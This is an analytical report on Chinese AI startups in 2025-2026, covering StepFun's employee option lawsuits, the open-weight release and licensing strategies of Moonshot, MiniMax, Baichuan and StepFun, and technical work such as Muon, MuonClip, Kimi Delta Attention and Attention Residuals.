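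*阶跃星辰困在期权诉讼里* (2026), a commentary by the Chinese outlet Lujiu Business Review, gives the terms of the options that some of StepFun's 2023 recruits accepted in place of cash. Their agreements gave a reference price of $10. Half of the options vested (were earned by the employee) after two years' service, and another quarter after each of the next two years.

This was a slow start by industry standards. Han Kun reports that many AI companies vest the first options after one year and the rest monthly. If such a plan vested a quarter after one year and the rest in equal monthly parts until the end of the fourth, an employee with 4,000 options would vest 1,000 after the first year and about 83 a month after that.

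| Time of leaving | Vested under StepFun's schedule | Vested under the faster plan |
|---|---|---|
| 18 months | 0 | 1,500 |
| 24 months | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| 30 months | 2,000 | 2,500 |
| 48 months | 4,000 | 4,000 |

StepFun started in April 2023, so nobody on its vesting schedule could have earned options before April 2025. By then the company had stopped advertising Maopaoya and decided to close it. A recruit who joined in March 2024, when StepFun presented its two apps, and left when Maopaoya shut down in September 2025 would have served 18 months and earned no options. If the same terms applied to product staff, they could lose their options as well as their jobs because of the repeated changes of plan.

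Departing employees who had stayed two years had earned some options, but they could not sell them on a stock exchange because StepFun was private. According to Caixin, StepFun did not buy the options back at the time set in the agreements. Caixin places most of the departures in a hard year for the company, so StepFun may have been saving cash, though it has not given that reason. The delay mattered because the company's value and legal structure changed in the following months.

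### From the Cayman Islands to Shanghai and Beijing

The options were for shares in StepFun Technology Limited, a Cayman Islands company. Chinese startups have often used this arrangement, known as a red-chip structure, in which investors and staff hold shares in an offshore parent company of the mainland Chinese business. It makes foreign investment and a listing abroad easier.

StepFun unwound this offshore structure in 2026. The Standard's *Chinese AI startup StepFun to unwind offshore structure* describes the decision as part of a rush by Chinese companies to comply with new regulatory guidance and preserve their chances of listing offshore. By the end of April StepFun had become a joint-stock company, the form it needed to list. Investors now valued the mainland company, but the former employees' agreements still referred to the Cayman Islands company.

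That spring, StepFun called or emailed at least 30 former employees about buying back their options. Lujiu reports that the company first offered 49 yuan, or about $7, per option. Some of them had joined with a reference price of $10, which dated from the company's first year, so the first offer was about 30% lower. StepFun later raised the offer to $10, but the two sides did not agree.

At least ten former StepFun employees have since sued in Beijing and Shanghai, according to four of them who spoke to Caixin. At least eight, in four court cases, want StepFun to transfer their options to the mainland company, then either buy the options at a price based on that company's current value or let them keep their stake through the listing. Two others accept a buyback in principle but want more than $10.

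### What the options might be worth

Caixin notes that StepFun was valued at $1 billion when the employees signed and at $10 billion after its funding round in May 2026. A $10 option would have become worth less than $100, because StepFun issued new shares between those dates and each old share became a smaller part of the company.

A rough ceiling is possible. Assume that $10 was the price of a share at the $1 billion valuation, which would mean 100 million shares. The funding round in 2026 raised nearly $2.5 billion, according to Huxiu. If the $10 billion includes that money, the existing shares were worth about $7.5 billion:

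$7.5 billion ÷ 100 million = $75 a share.

The true figure must be lower, since StepFun also sold shares in earlier rounds. An option's value also depends on the exercise price, which is what the employee pays to turn it into a share. If that price is close to zero, the option is worth about as much as the share. If the exercise price is the $10 reference price, the option is worth $10 less than the share, so a buyback at $10 implies a share value of $20, still far below the ceiling.

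Caixin reports that StepFun had set aside nearly 100 million yuan, about $14 million, for the buyback. That would pay for about 1.4 million options at $10 each. Buying the same number at $75 would cost about $107 million, roughly 4% of what StepFun raised in the latest round. The company could have afforded a much better offer by the time the lawsuits began, so a shortage of cash is a poor explanation for its position in 2026.

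Concern about precedent may explain more. According to Han Kun, AI companies reserve 10 to 20% of their equity for staff before listing. If StepFun is typical, its whole pool would be worth $1 billion to $2 billion at the May valuation. How it treats former employees matters to everyone who still holds part of that pool. A generous settlement could encourage further claims, but recruits might ask for cash instead of equity if the terms were harsh.

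### StepFun's side

StepFun had not replied publicly when Sina Technology's *曝阶跃星辰与前员工对簿公堂* (2026) appeared on 5 December. Lujiu's commentator, though mostly critical of the company, makes the fullest case for it, pointing out that a company preparing to list needs clear ownership and that former employees with rights in an old offshore entity complicate the regulator's review. StepFun also has to finance new models and a phone.

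The commentary's better argument is that the price investors paid at a $10 billion valuation does not establish in court what an option on an ordinary share is worth. Those investors may have received protections that ordinary shares lack, such as being paid first if the company fails. The option agreement may also contain its own rule for pricing a buyback, in which case the latest valuation could be irrelevant.

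These arguments justify some discount, but hardly an opening offer below the 2023 reference price after the company's value had risen tenfold. They also don't explain why StepFun missed the agreed buyback deadline. If StepFun had paid on time in 2025, the former employees could not have cited the May 2026 valuation. A strict reading of the contract might limit them to what they would have received in 2025, perhaps with interest. A more sympathetic reading would let them share in the gain, on the view that they carried the risk for another year.

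### In court

Three Shanghai lawsuits brought by former staff have had hearings since June 2026, Sina Technology reports. Some of the plaintiffs withdrew, and a court dismissed one claim at first instance. Sina gives no reasons for the withdrawals or the dismissal. The plaintiffs who withdrew may have had weak cases, settled privately or decided they no longer wanted to continue.

Two earlier disputes at Xiaohongshu, a social media company known abroad as RedNote, suggest how mainland courts approach offshore options. Red Star News's *前技术负责人入职将满两年被裁* (2026) describes a sales manager whom the company dismissed five months before his first options vested. Xiaohongshu argued that the offshore company that granted the options was separate from the mainland employer, and that mainland courts should not hear the case. A Guangzhou court found that the same founder controlled both companies and that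 the dismissal was unlawful. It awarded him about 730,000 yuan for the lost options, and the two sides settled on appeal for about 660,000.

A former technical lead at Xiaohongshu lost a similar claim because the courts found that the company had lawfully dismissed him for absence. A lawyer interviewed by Red Star News said the two cases differed mainly in whether the dismissal was lawful.

The Guangzhou ruling may help StepFun's former employees argue that a mainland company is responsible for options granted offshore. It is less useful for establishing the amount, because the sales manager sought compensation for options that an unlawful dismissal had prevented him from earning, while the StepFun dispute is largely about the price and present form of options granted years earlier. Anyone who resigned from StepFun would also find it hard to argue unlawful dismissal.

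Three Beijing cases were still undecided in early December after a hearing at the Haidian District court on 14 October, according to DoNews's *阶跃星辰前员工集体起诉期权回购纠纷* (2026). The article is labelled as AI-generated, so the hearing date is less certain than the existence of the lawsuits, which Caixin confirmed with the former employees.

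## From closed models to published weights, 2025 to 2026

StepFun published the weights of its newest flagship model, Step 5 Preview, on 15 October 2026, the day after the reported hearing in Beijing over its former employees' options. At the start of 2025, only Baichuan had published the weights of a large language model, but by October 2026 all four companies had done so.

Companies can open a model to different degrees. Besides the weights, they can publish a technical report on how they built it, and the training code and data that would let others rebuild it. The licence sets out who may make money from the model.

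### What each company released

Baichuan published the weights of general models in 2023, but not those of Baichuan 3 and Baichuan 4, its main models of 2024. It resumed publishing weights in early 2025 with its M1 medical series. MiniMax released MiniMax-01, with weights and a technical report, five days before DeepSeek released R1, so neither company took the idea of publishing weights from R1. Moonshot is more likely to have imitated DeepSeek, because it released k1.5 without weights on the same day as R1, then published the weights of its next flagship, K2.

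Moonshot released K2 in July 2025 under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use, but added one condition. Any product with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue had to display "Kimi K2" prominently, according to the licence text Willison (2026) quotes in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*. K2.5 had the same condition in January 2026 with only the name changed, according to a comment copied in *Kimi Released Kimi K2.5, Open-Source Visual SOTA-Agentic Model*. Clauday's *Kimi K2.7-Code* reports another modified MIT licence for a programming model in June 2026.

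The terms for K3, the 2.8-trillion-parameter model of July 2026, were stricter than those for K2. A company that sells access to models must "enter into a separate agreement with Moonshot AI" before using K3 commercially if it and its affiliates together have taken in more than $20 million over any twelve months. That averages about $1.7 million a month, a twelfth of the K2 threshold, and every large cloud company far exceeds it.

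K3 was also an unusually full release. Moonshot published a technical report and three pieces of infrastructure code. 李 (2026), in *在K3爆火之际，来聊聊Kimi的商业化前景*, lists these as a training framework, a set of attention routines and a system for running agents. The model card, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, puts the weights and the code repository under the new licence. It includes no training data, so outsiders can run and study K3 but can't reproduce it.

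MiniMax used a modified MIT licence for earlier M2 models but a non-commercial one for M2.7 in April 2026, according to the blog post *MiniMax Releases M2.7 Model* (2026). On its launch page, MiniMax promised to open its next model, M3. TMTPost reported that on 31 July the company released H3, its first open model for generating media such as images and video. MiniMax also planned to publish a model with 2.7 trillion parameters as early as the third quarter, according to a report by The Information relayed in *MiniMax plans China's biggest AI model, and will open-source it* (Constantin, 2026).

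StepFun published Step 3 in July 2025 under Apache 2.0, another permissive licence, and released Step 3.7 Flash in May 2026. It published Step 5 Preview's weights in two number formats, along with a technical blog post and developer tools, according to 每日经济新闻's *阶跃Step 5 Preview权重开放* (2026), which does not list training data among the released materials.

By mid-2026 the companies had begun to sell some models for a while before giving them away.

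| Model (2026) | Company | Paid service | Weights | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot | 27 January | 27 January | none |
| Kimi K2.7-Code | Moonshot | 12 June | 12 June | none |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | 16 July | 27 July | 11 days |
| Step 5 Preview | StepFun | 20 September | 15 October | 25 days |
| M3.1 Flash | MiniMax | 19 October | 23 October | 4 days |

The StepFun launch date is from 凤凰网科技's *阶跃发布旗舰模型Step 5 Preview* (2026), and the MiniMax dates are from TechNode's *MiniMax releases open weights for 428-billion-parameter M3.1 Flash model* (2026). M2.7 and K3.1 Pro had also started as paid services only. TechNode reported the K3.1 Pro release on 5 November in *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026).

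In its *Kimi K3 Tech Blog*, Moonshot AI explained K3's delay by saying it was working out technical details with hosting partners and the maintainers of open-source software. That is plausible for a model whose files take up 1.56 terabytes. But a short delay also prevents others from selling a company's model while public interest is highest.

### What a company gains by giving a model away

Publishing weights can replace some of the advertising that Moonshot used to buy. Nearly 3,700 developers were reportedly waiting to download K3's weights before they appeared, and the model received more than 4,000 likes on the sharing site Hugging Face within half an hour. These numbers were small compared with Kimi's audience, but developers choose the models that their companies' software will call thousands of times a day.

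Some people who download a model also find better ways to run it. Huawei announced software for running K3.1 Pro on its own chips, which matters to a company that US export controls cut off from the best American chips. Competitors can also build on what a company publishes, as Moonshot did with DeepSeek's V3.

Companies that host a model's published weights also supply their own chips. *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 suspends new subscriptions after 48-hour requested visit surge* (Liu and Zhang, 2026) reports that Moonshot stopped accepting new consumer subscriptions on 19 July, three days after launching K3, because requests were close to its capacity. *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry* (Shen, 2026), published in the South China Morning Post, connects the pause to China's wider shortage of AI chips. A company short of capacity turns customers away if it is the only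 seller, but eight days later other companies could host K3 and serve them.

The benefit for recruitment and fundraising is less direct. Engineers can read a technical report and see whether they'd like to work with the people who wrote it. Investors can have a published model tested on machines the startup doesn't control, which makes it harder for the startup to exaggerate the model's abilities. This only helps a company whose model is good, since outsiders can also confirm that a model is mediocre.

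### The reasons they gave

The Moonshot researcher whose blog post Kellogg translated put reputation first among the reasons for publishing K2. Comparing how many candidates with offers from both Moonshot and DeepSeek chose Moonshot before and after July 2025 could help show whether the release improved recruiting, but Moonshot's figures are not public. Moonshot tends to hire through friends, which suggests that public reputation matters less to its recruiting, though those friends may have found the company easier to recommend once K2 was famous.

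The researcher also objected to the hidden workflows behind large companies' chatbots. A published model can't rely on them, because it has to perform on other people's machines. This claim is easier to test, because anyone can run the weights and compare the results with Moonshot's. Moonshot's Kimi Vendor Verifier project also checks the companies that host its models.

Yang Zhilin told Reddit users in November 2025 that Moonshot would keep its open-source strategy. *Moonshot AI’s CEO Says Reported USD4.6 Million Cost of Training Kimi K2* (Lv, 2025) describes the strategy as one of three ways Moonshot hoped to stand out, along with new architectures and low costs. Yang kept the strategy for K3, although he also asked large hosts to pay.

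Yan Junjie said MiniMax published its weights because it needed a technology brand. If that brand attracted business customers, their spending should have grown after January 2025, and it did. Li's figures for MiniMax's total revenue and app revenue imply that everything other than apps brought in about $26 million in 2025, up from roughly $9 million in 2024. This growth fits Yan's explanation, but MiniMax's models also improved a great deal that year, and the accounts don't show how much each contributed.

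MiniMax's conduct with M2.7 fits his explanation less well. The model's licence required prior written authorisation for commercial use (MiniMax, 2026). In a Hugging Face discussion titled *license*, a developer asked whether that included using a downloaded copy to write a commercial application. According to BestHub, the licence, read literally, forbade this. MiniMax's head of developer relations, Ryan Lee, replied that such use was "absolutely allowed and free", and the company added a clause listing permitted free uses, including personal use for programming and non-commercial research by universities. Companies that wanted to sell M2.7 to others still needed permission.

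MiniMax published those terms three months after listing in Hong Kong. It would not have changed the licence if it had wanted only publicity. The quick correction suggests that it still cared what developers thought and had mainly wanted to stop other hosts from selling its model.

### What followed K2.5 and K3

Cheng reports in *Moonshot AI sees overseas revenue surge as Kimi K2.5 gains traction abroad* that Moonshot told investors its paying users worldwide had quadrupled within days of K2.5's release in January 2026, and that its revenue from abroad had overtaken its revenue from China. K2.5 also ranked third on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers use models from many companies.

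Moonshot made these claims to people it wanted money from, though the OpenRouter ranking is independent evidence of demand. A larger problem is that Moonshot released the paid service and the weights on the same day, so it is unclear whether users came because K2.5 was open, because it was good, or because it cost less than American models.

The delay in releasing K3's weights helps separate these causes a little. By 19 July Moonshot had so many customers that it stopped accepting new ones, but nobody could download K3 until 27 July. 智东西's *OpenRouter周榜全球第二，这个国产模型终于开源了* (2026) reported that StepFun's Step 5 Preview was also in heavy use by the day its weights were published, ranking second on OpenRouter with about 18.8 trillion tokens over seven days. In both cases demand came before the weights. Both companies had promised to publish them, and the promise may have attracted attention, but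 most consumers who subscribe to a chatbot have no use for a file of more than a terabyte, so the models' quality and price probably mattered more.

The reaction to K3 was partly due to how close it came to the best American models. It scored 67.5 on DeepSWE, a software engineering test, against 70.0 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 73.0 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. On BrowseComp, which tests web research, it scored 91.2 and beat both. Gordon (2026), in *Markets may have just experienced their second DeepSeek shock*, reports Moonshot as saying that K3 "substantially outperformed" GPT-5.6 Sol. Moonshot made that claim only about optimising the low-level code that runs on AI chips, and said in its launch post that K3 trailed both models overall.

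Investors still reacted strongly. Shares in Z.ai, Moonshot's most direct competitor among the tigers, fell by almost 30% the next day. Shares in the chipmaker TSMC fell by 7%, though chip shares were already falling. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* describes American companies moving routine work to cheap open-weight models and saving the expensive ones for their hardest problems. Gordon (2026), in *China’s Moonshot, Z.AI, and DeepSeek are challenging U.S. AI labs*, reports that the programming company Cursor had built its Composer 2 agent on K2.5, and that Coinbase's chief executive said the crypto company had halved its AI spending partly by steering staff to Kimi. By then, the US Congress was looking into American companies' use of Chinese models.

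Some doubted that K3 was as strong as its scores suggested. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* points to weaker results in mathematics and in a British test of hacking ability, and suggests that Moonshot may have used distillation, training a model on a stronger model's answers. Uneven results are weak evidence of distillation, because a company that spent most of its effort on programming and office work would also produce an uneven model.

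### When other companies sell the same model

Ameya Kanitkar of Larridin, which measures companies' use of AI, told Gordon that a company hosting someone else's open model has only two real costs, "GPUs and energy". This matters to Moonshot because it depends on API customers, who could move to another host by changing a few lines of code. DIGITIMES's *Moonshot AI welcomes Musk challenge as enterprise API revenue hits 70%* (2026) reports that businesses using the API supplied 70% of Moonshot's revenue by July. 中财网's *月之暗面K3发布ARR暴增至3亿美元 商业化加速兑现* (2026), citing a research note, gives 70% as the API's share of business revenue alone.

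Suppose Moonshot charges p per million tokens and spends c on computing. With private weights and total use V, its gross profit is V(p − c). If it publishes the weights, total use becomes W, a fraction f of it moves to other hosts at the same price, and those hosts pay Moonshot a share s of their revenue. Gross profit is then

W[(1 − f)(p − c) + fsp].

Moonshot charges $15 per million output tokens for K3. It has not published its costs, but an assumed cost of $6 would give the 60% margin that industry insiders described before the 2024 price war. At that cost, if half of all use moves to other companies that host the model and they pay Moonshot nothing, Moonshot needs twice as much total use to earn what it would have earned with private weights. If they pay Moonshot 30% of their revenue, it needs only a third more.

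According to Internet Info Agency (2026), Moonshot asked Microsoft, Amazon and Google for a 30 percent share in August. The talks were at an early stage, and the sides disagreed about access to data and about auditing the number of tokens. The auditing dispute is hard to avoid because Moonshot can't see how much K3 is used on another company's machines, so it would have to trust the host's count or inspect it. Outlook Business reports that Moonshot has signed similar deals with smaller cloud platforms, and that the Chinese IT company Chinasoft International confirmed one in July.

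A revenue share also makes it harder for other hosts to undercut Moonshot's own price. A host with computing costs of $6 could sell K3 for just above $6 if it owed Moonshot nothing. If it owes 30% of its revenue, it has to charge at least $6 ÷ 0.7, or about $8.57, to break even.

On the day the weights came out, Willison found seven hosts selling K3 through OpenRouter, most of them at Moonshot's own price. The feared undercutting had not begun, although first-day prices are a poor guide to prices a year later. K3 was expensive to run, and hosts with enough machines for it were often large enough to need an agreement. Few customers could avoid the hosts altogether because, as Fortune (2026) notes, companies that run an open model themselves need technical staff and rented chips.

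Moonshot also charged far more for K3 than other open models cost. It charged $15 for the same amount of output that DeepSeek sold for $0.87 with V4-Pro. Customers who paid that price must have thought K3's answers were worth the difference. After R1 came out in 2025, startups could still escape the price pressure by offering answers that customers would pay more for. Publishing K3's weights did not immediately remove that advantage, because a rival host still had to run the same model on the same kind of chips.

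So far, Moonshot's revenue has grown while it gave its models away. Its annual recurring revenue tripled between March and mid-June 2026, before K3, when its main models were all free to download. DoNews' *月之暗面Kimi K3驱动年收冲刺20亿美元* (2026), a machine-written brief and therefore a weaker source, reports that it tripled again by August. Higher revenue doesn't necessarily mean profit, though, and Dina (2026) calls open-weight AI "a hard way to make money" in The Next Web's *Moonshot chases $50bn valuation with a double raise*.

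### Baichuan opens M3 and closes M4

Baichuan went the other way. It published the weights of its medical model M3 in January 2026 and kept those of M4 private when it released that model in May. (MiniMax's M3 is unrelated.)

Baichuan's customers help to explain the difference. A programmer can try a new open model in an afternoon and recommend it to colleagues, so Moonshot and StepFun gain a lot from free downloads. Hospitals buy slowly and want evidence from clinical use, connections to their record systems and a supplier that will take responsibility for mistakes. Thousands of downloads by developers do little to meet these requirements. Rival suppliers can also train a free medical model further on their own patient records and sell the result to the same hospitals. Publishing M3 could make Baichuan known to doctors and researchers. Once they knew the company, publishing M4 would have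 benefited it less and helped its rivals more.

Baichuan may have had other reasons, including the risk that someone would alter a medical model and misuse it. But if that had been the main concern, it would have applied to M3 as well.

### Openness and financial need

A shortage of money was probably not what led these companies to publish their weights. By 2026 Baichuan had cut its staff, stopped working on general models and lost two co-founders, yet it did not publish the weights of its newest model. Moonshot and StepFun each raised more than $2 billion in May 2026, and each still published a flagship model within the next five months. In January 2025 MiniMax probably had enough cash to last more than two years.

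Competition and official approval would have pushed the four companies towards publishing even if they had been well funded. DeepSeek published its models with a profitable fund behind it, and Alibaba published Qwen models while spending billions on its own shares. By 2026 almost every Chinese developer released weights, so a startup that kept an ordinary model private would have had to sell it against free alternatives from much richer companies. On 17 July 2026, the day after K3's launch, President Xi Jinping told a Shanghai conference that China should encourage open source.

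A company that needs attention can publish its weights to save on advertising, while one that needs income may keep its model private so that nobody else can sell it. The companies' licence terms followed their bargaining position more closely than their cash. Moonshot asked for little more than a label on K2 in 2025, when it had to win back developers whom DeepSeek had impressed. It asked large hosts for money once they wanted K3. MiniMax tightened its terms for M2.7 after its earlier M2 models had gained users, then loosened them a little when developers complained.

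Financial pressure probably affected the timing of Moonshot's switch to published weights. The company had no advertising and its app was losing users, so it could use a free model as a cheap way to regain attention. But it lacked attention and chips well before it was short of cash.

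## Long-term research under financial pressure, 2025 to 2026

Much of the research that Moonshot published in 2025 and 2026 was about getting more out of its scarce chips. Such work can be short-term or long-term, where long-term means that a method's benefit is uncertain and lies beyond the company's next product release. A company whose leaders fear for its survival has a reason to cut long-term research first, since outsiders may not notice the loss for a year or two.

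Technical reports are better evidence about long-term research than founders' interviews, because they give dates and describe experiments and results that other researchers can try to repeat. But companies seldom write up cancelled projects, so published papers make a research programme look more successful than it was.

### Muon and MuonClip

Most developers train their models with an optimiser called AdamW, which adjusts each parameter separately. In 2024 the researcher Keller Jordan and colleagues, who did not work for Moonshot, introduced an alternative called Muon. Most of a model's parameters are arranged in large grids called matrices, and Muon adjusts each matrix as a whole.

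An ordinary update to a matrix tends to push hard in a few directions and hardly at all in the rest, so the model learns slowly in the neglected directions. Muon gives every direction about the same push. An update M can be written as UΣVᵀ, where U and V describe the directions and Σ holds the strength of the push in each. Muon drops Σ and uses

UVᵀ,

which sets every strength to 1. Computing this exactly takes too long, so Muon scales the matrix down and then approximates the answer in five rounds of multiplication. Each round turns a strength s into

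3.4445s − 4.7750s³ + 2.0315s⁵.

A strength of 0.1 becomes 0.34 after one round and 0.99 after two. Later rounds keep it roughly around 1, which is accurate enough.

Muon had worked well on small models, but nobody had shown that it would work on large ones. *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training* (Liu, Su and colleagues, 2025) describes two problems Moonshot found when it tried. One was that some parameters kept growing until the number format could no longer represent them precisely. The team fixed this with weight decay, a standard technique that shrinks every parameter slightly at each step.

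The size of Muon's adjustments also depended on the shape of the matrix. For a matrix with A rows and B columns, the typical adjustment is √(1/max(A, B)). If the longer side is 4,096, that is about 0.016, while AdamW's adjustments are usually between 0.2 and 0.4. Moonshot multiplied each adjustment by 0.2 × √max(A, B), which brings the typical size to 0.2 for every matrix. It could then reuse settings already tuned for AdamW.

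The team compared the Muon and AdamW optimisers on five model sizes, from 399 million to 1.5 billion parameters. It searched for the best AdamW settings and gave Muon the same ones, which if anything favoured AdamW. Muon reached the same accuracy as AdamW with about 52% of the computing. The curves fitted to these results move slightly closer together as computing increases, so the saving on a very large model was probably smaller.

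Moonshot then trained two versions of Moonlight, a 16-billion-parameter model, on the same 1.2 trillion tokens. The Muon version scored 37.2 on HumanEval, a programming test, against 29.3 for the AdamW version, and 19.8 against 16.1 on a mathematics test. The two scored almost equally on general knowledge, and the Muon version scored lower on one set of reasoning tasks, 43.2 against 45.3.

Outside evidence mostly supports this. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) reports that Muon matched or beat AdamW throughout tests on two models, with 30 billion and 72 billion parameters. The largest of those runs used about 5 × 10²² operations. Training K2 took about 3 × 10²⁴, or sixty times as many, by the usual estimate of six operations per active parameter per token.

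Muon caused a new problem during K2's development, in attention, the part of the model that lets it use earlier text. For each new token, the model computes a list of numbers called a query and compares it with a similar list, called a key, for every earlier token. Each comparison produces a score, and tokens with higher scores have more influence on the next word. In a medium-sized Muon run, the scores quickly rose above 1,000, according to *论文专题讲解:Kimi K2* (2025), a blog's guide to the K2 paper. Scores that large can let one token crowd out all the others and may make training unstable.

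MuonClip, Moonshot's modified version, checks the largest score after every training step. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2*, the launch post, gives the rule. If the largest score exceeds a threshold t, the optimiser computes

η = t ÷ (largest score)

and shrinks the parameters behind the queries and keys so that their product falls by the factor η. K2's threshold was 100. If the largest score were 400, η would be 0.25, and halving both the queries and the keys would bring the score back to 100. During K2's first 70,000 steps, 12.7% of the attention heads (units that each compute their own scores) needed this correction at least once. After that, every head stayed below the threshold and the mechanism stopped acting.

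Moonshot trained K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens without a spike in its error rate, according to the technical report *Kimi K2* (2025). A bad spike can force a team to go back to an earlier saved copy of the model and repeat days of work. Moonshot didn't train a second K2 with the AdamW optimizer for comparison, which would have been very expensive, so it is unknown how much the optimizer it used saved at full size.

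Muon's benefits went mainly to companies that kept training models from scratch. When Moonshot used it only to fine-tune a finished Alibaba model, the model scored 85.8 on a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 89.8 with Adam. Research on Muon therefore made the most sense for a company that expected to train more base models, even though the first gain came within five months.

### Attention over long texts

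The computation needed for ordinary attention grows quickly as texts get longer, because the model compares each token with all the earlier ones. A text of T tokens needs about T²/2 comparisons. That is 50 million for 10,000 tokens and 500 billion, or 10,000 times as many, for a million. The model also has to keep a record of every earlier token in memory, called the cache, which grows with the text. Better software can make each comparison more efficient, but the number of comparisons still grows in the same way, as *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) points out.

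Linear attention replaces the growing cache with a fixed-size memory that the model updates as it reads, so the millionth token takes no more work than the thousandth. But a fixed-size memory can't hold every detail of a long text, so it may keep the gist of a contract and lose an exact figure.

MiniMax bet heavily on linear attention in MiniMax-01, released in January 2025. Seven of every eight attention layers were linear, and the eighth used ordinary attention so that the model could still find exact details. Five months later, MiniMax used the same design in M1, a reasoning model. It reported that M1 needed about a quarter as much computation as DeepSeek's R1 to write 100,000 tokens. This was an advantage because reasoning models often write thousands of words of working before they answer.

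MiniMax gave up its mixed attention design in October 2025 with M2, which used full attention in every attention layer. MiniMax's engineers explained that the mixed design had matched full attention on standard tests when the models were small, but in larger models it was weaker at reasoning that connects several distant pieces of information. The supporting software was also less mature, which made it harder, for example, to reuse stored text between requests, and the design's fixed memory was sensitive to low-precision numbers. These problems removed part of the theoretical saving in practice.

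M2 was a model for programming and for agents, which can fail an entire task because of one mistake in a long chain of steps. Its running costs were lower even without linear attention because it used only 10 billion parameters per token, compared with about 46 billion for MiniMax-01. With such a product to sell, MiniMax had good reason to choose the safer method. A company with no deadline might have kept working on linear attention until it solved the reasoning problem, but even a patient laboratory should drop a method after bad results. MiniMax's technical reasons are specific enough that fear for its survival adds little to the explanation.

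By August 2026 MiniMax's stated goals were near-term. Yan Junjie told investors that M3.1 should cost about a third as much to run as M3 had at launch, and that MiniMax would pass on some of the saving through lower prices, 第一财经 reported. Its engineers were also adapting M3 to Chinese chips. Yan named cybersecurity and chip design as candidates for the next important uses, partly because results in those fields are fairly easy to check. Reinforcement learning works best when results can be checked, so this is a sensible research programme, but most of it should produce results within a release or two.

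Moonshot decided in favor of linear attention in the same month that MiniMax abandoned it. *Kimi Linear* (2025) presents an experimental model with 48 billion parameters, in which three of every four attention layers use a new linear method called Kimi Delta Attention and the fourth uses full attention.

Older linear methods tended to add each new item to the memory whether or not the memory already held it. Kimi Delta Attention first works out what the memory would return for the new token's key, and then writes only the correction. *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) gives the update, which in simpler notation is

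W′ = WD + β(v − WDk)kᵀ.

W is the old memory and W′ the new one, k is the token's key, v is the value to store with it, and β sets the strength of the correction. D makes the memory fade. An earlier method, Gated DeltaNet, faded the whole memory at one rate. Kimi Delta Attention gives each feature its own rate, so the model can keep some information for a long time while clearing the rest.

Moonshot trained the new model and a full-attention version with the same recipe. *Kimi Linear* reports that the new model scored 51.0 on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, compared with 47.2 for full attention and 47.9 for a mixed design based on Gated DeltaNet. The cache shrank by up to 75%, as expected when three in four layers no longer need one. With a million tokens of context, the model generated text up to six times as fast.

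MiniMax's experience was a reason for caution, since its mixed design had also looked good at small sizes. Moonshot nevertheless used Kimi Delta Attention in K3, a model 58 times as large, in July 2026. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* confirms that K3 kept it in three of every four layers. K3 scored close to the best American models on programming and beat two of them at web research, so a serious weakness in connecting distant facts is unlikely. But there is no full-attention K3 to compare it with, so its scores can't show whether the new method made it any worse.

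### Attention Residuals

A language model processes text through a stack of layers. In the standard design, each layer adds its output to a running total, and the next layer works from that total. Every output has equal weight, so in a stack of 54 layers, an early layer's output is one of 54 contributions, and a later layer can't separate it from the rest. Later layers also have to produce larger and larger outputs to affect the total.

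Moonshot's Kimi Team proposed a change in *Attention Residuals* (2026). The standard input to layer l is a plain sum of everything before it,

h = v₀ + v₁ + … + vₗ₋₁,

where v₀ represents the original token and each later v is one layer's output. The new method uses a weighted average,

h = α₀v₀ + α₁v₁ + … + αₗ₋₁vₗ₋₁,

in which the weights add up to 1 and depend on the content. To set them, each layer has one learned list of numbers, which the model compares with every earlier output. This is the same idea as attention over text, applied to layers instead of words.

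Keeping every layer's output available takes a lot of memory and communication when a model is spread over many machines. So the team grouped the layers into about eight blocks, added up the outputs within each block as before, and applied the weights only to the block totals.

The main test used five model sizes, each with the standard design, the full new method and the block version. The team chose the training settings to suit the standard design, then fitted a curve to each design's results. Near the top of the computing range, the block version's curve gave an error of 1.692, against 1.714 for the standard design with the same amount of computing. The standard design would have needed 1.25 times as much computing to reach 1.692. The new method slowed training by less than 4% and answering by less than 2%.

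Suppose a training run with the standard design costs $10 million in computing. With a 1.25-fold gain, the same result needs

$10 million ÷ 1.25 = $8 million.

The saving is 20%, not 25%. If training is also 4% slower, the cost rises to $8.32 million and the saving falls to about $1.7 million, or 17%. For a company short of chips, the time saved may matter more than the money. A run that would have occupied the whole cluster for 100 days now takes about 83, leaving 17 days for experiments or for serving customers. Moonshot could instead spend the full $10 million and get a better model.

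The team also trained a 48-billion-parameter model on 1.4 trillion tokens. Its score rose from 36.9 to 44.4 on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, and from 53.5 to 57.1 on a mathematics test. The abstract describes improvement on every task, but the MMLU-Pro score stayed at 52.2. The GPQA-Diamond gain is probably overstated, since the test has only 198 questions and 7.5 points is about 15 of them. The small but steady gains on other tests are more convincing.

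Moonshot's researchers were looking for a method their company could use, and they gave up some accuracy to get it. The most accurate version they tried computed a new comparison list from the text at every layer and had an error of 1.731 on a medium-sized model. They rejected it because it would slow down answers and add parameters. The full method had an error of 1.737 and the block version 1.746, and Moonshot chose the block version for large models because it cost less to run.

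A blog commentary also titled *Attention Residuals* (2026) warned in March that many new designs work in medium-sized models but lose their advantage in the largest ones. Four months later, Moonshot used the method in K3. The company reports that K3 gets about 2.5 times as much from its computing as K2 did, through Attention Residuals, Kimi Delta Attention, a new way of dividing work among parts of the model, and better data. If the 1.25-fold gain from Attention Residuals held at K3's size, the other changes together contributed a factor of two. Moonshot hasn't published enough to confirm how much each change contributed.

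### StepFun's plan and its results

Jiang Daxin planned for StepFun to build models for single kinds of media, then a unified model, and then a world model. The plan extended further into the future than anything in Moonshot's papers. With a world model, a robot could predict what would happen if it pushed a cup. Nobody could say in 2023 when such a model would work or who would pay for it.

StepFun did the early part of its long-term research thoroughly. By May 2025 it had models for all the main kinds of media, and Step 3, released that July, could reason about both text and images. Step 3 met the deadline Jiang had set for a reasoning model, which he had called Step R1.

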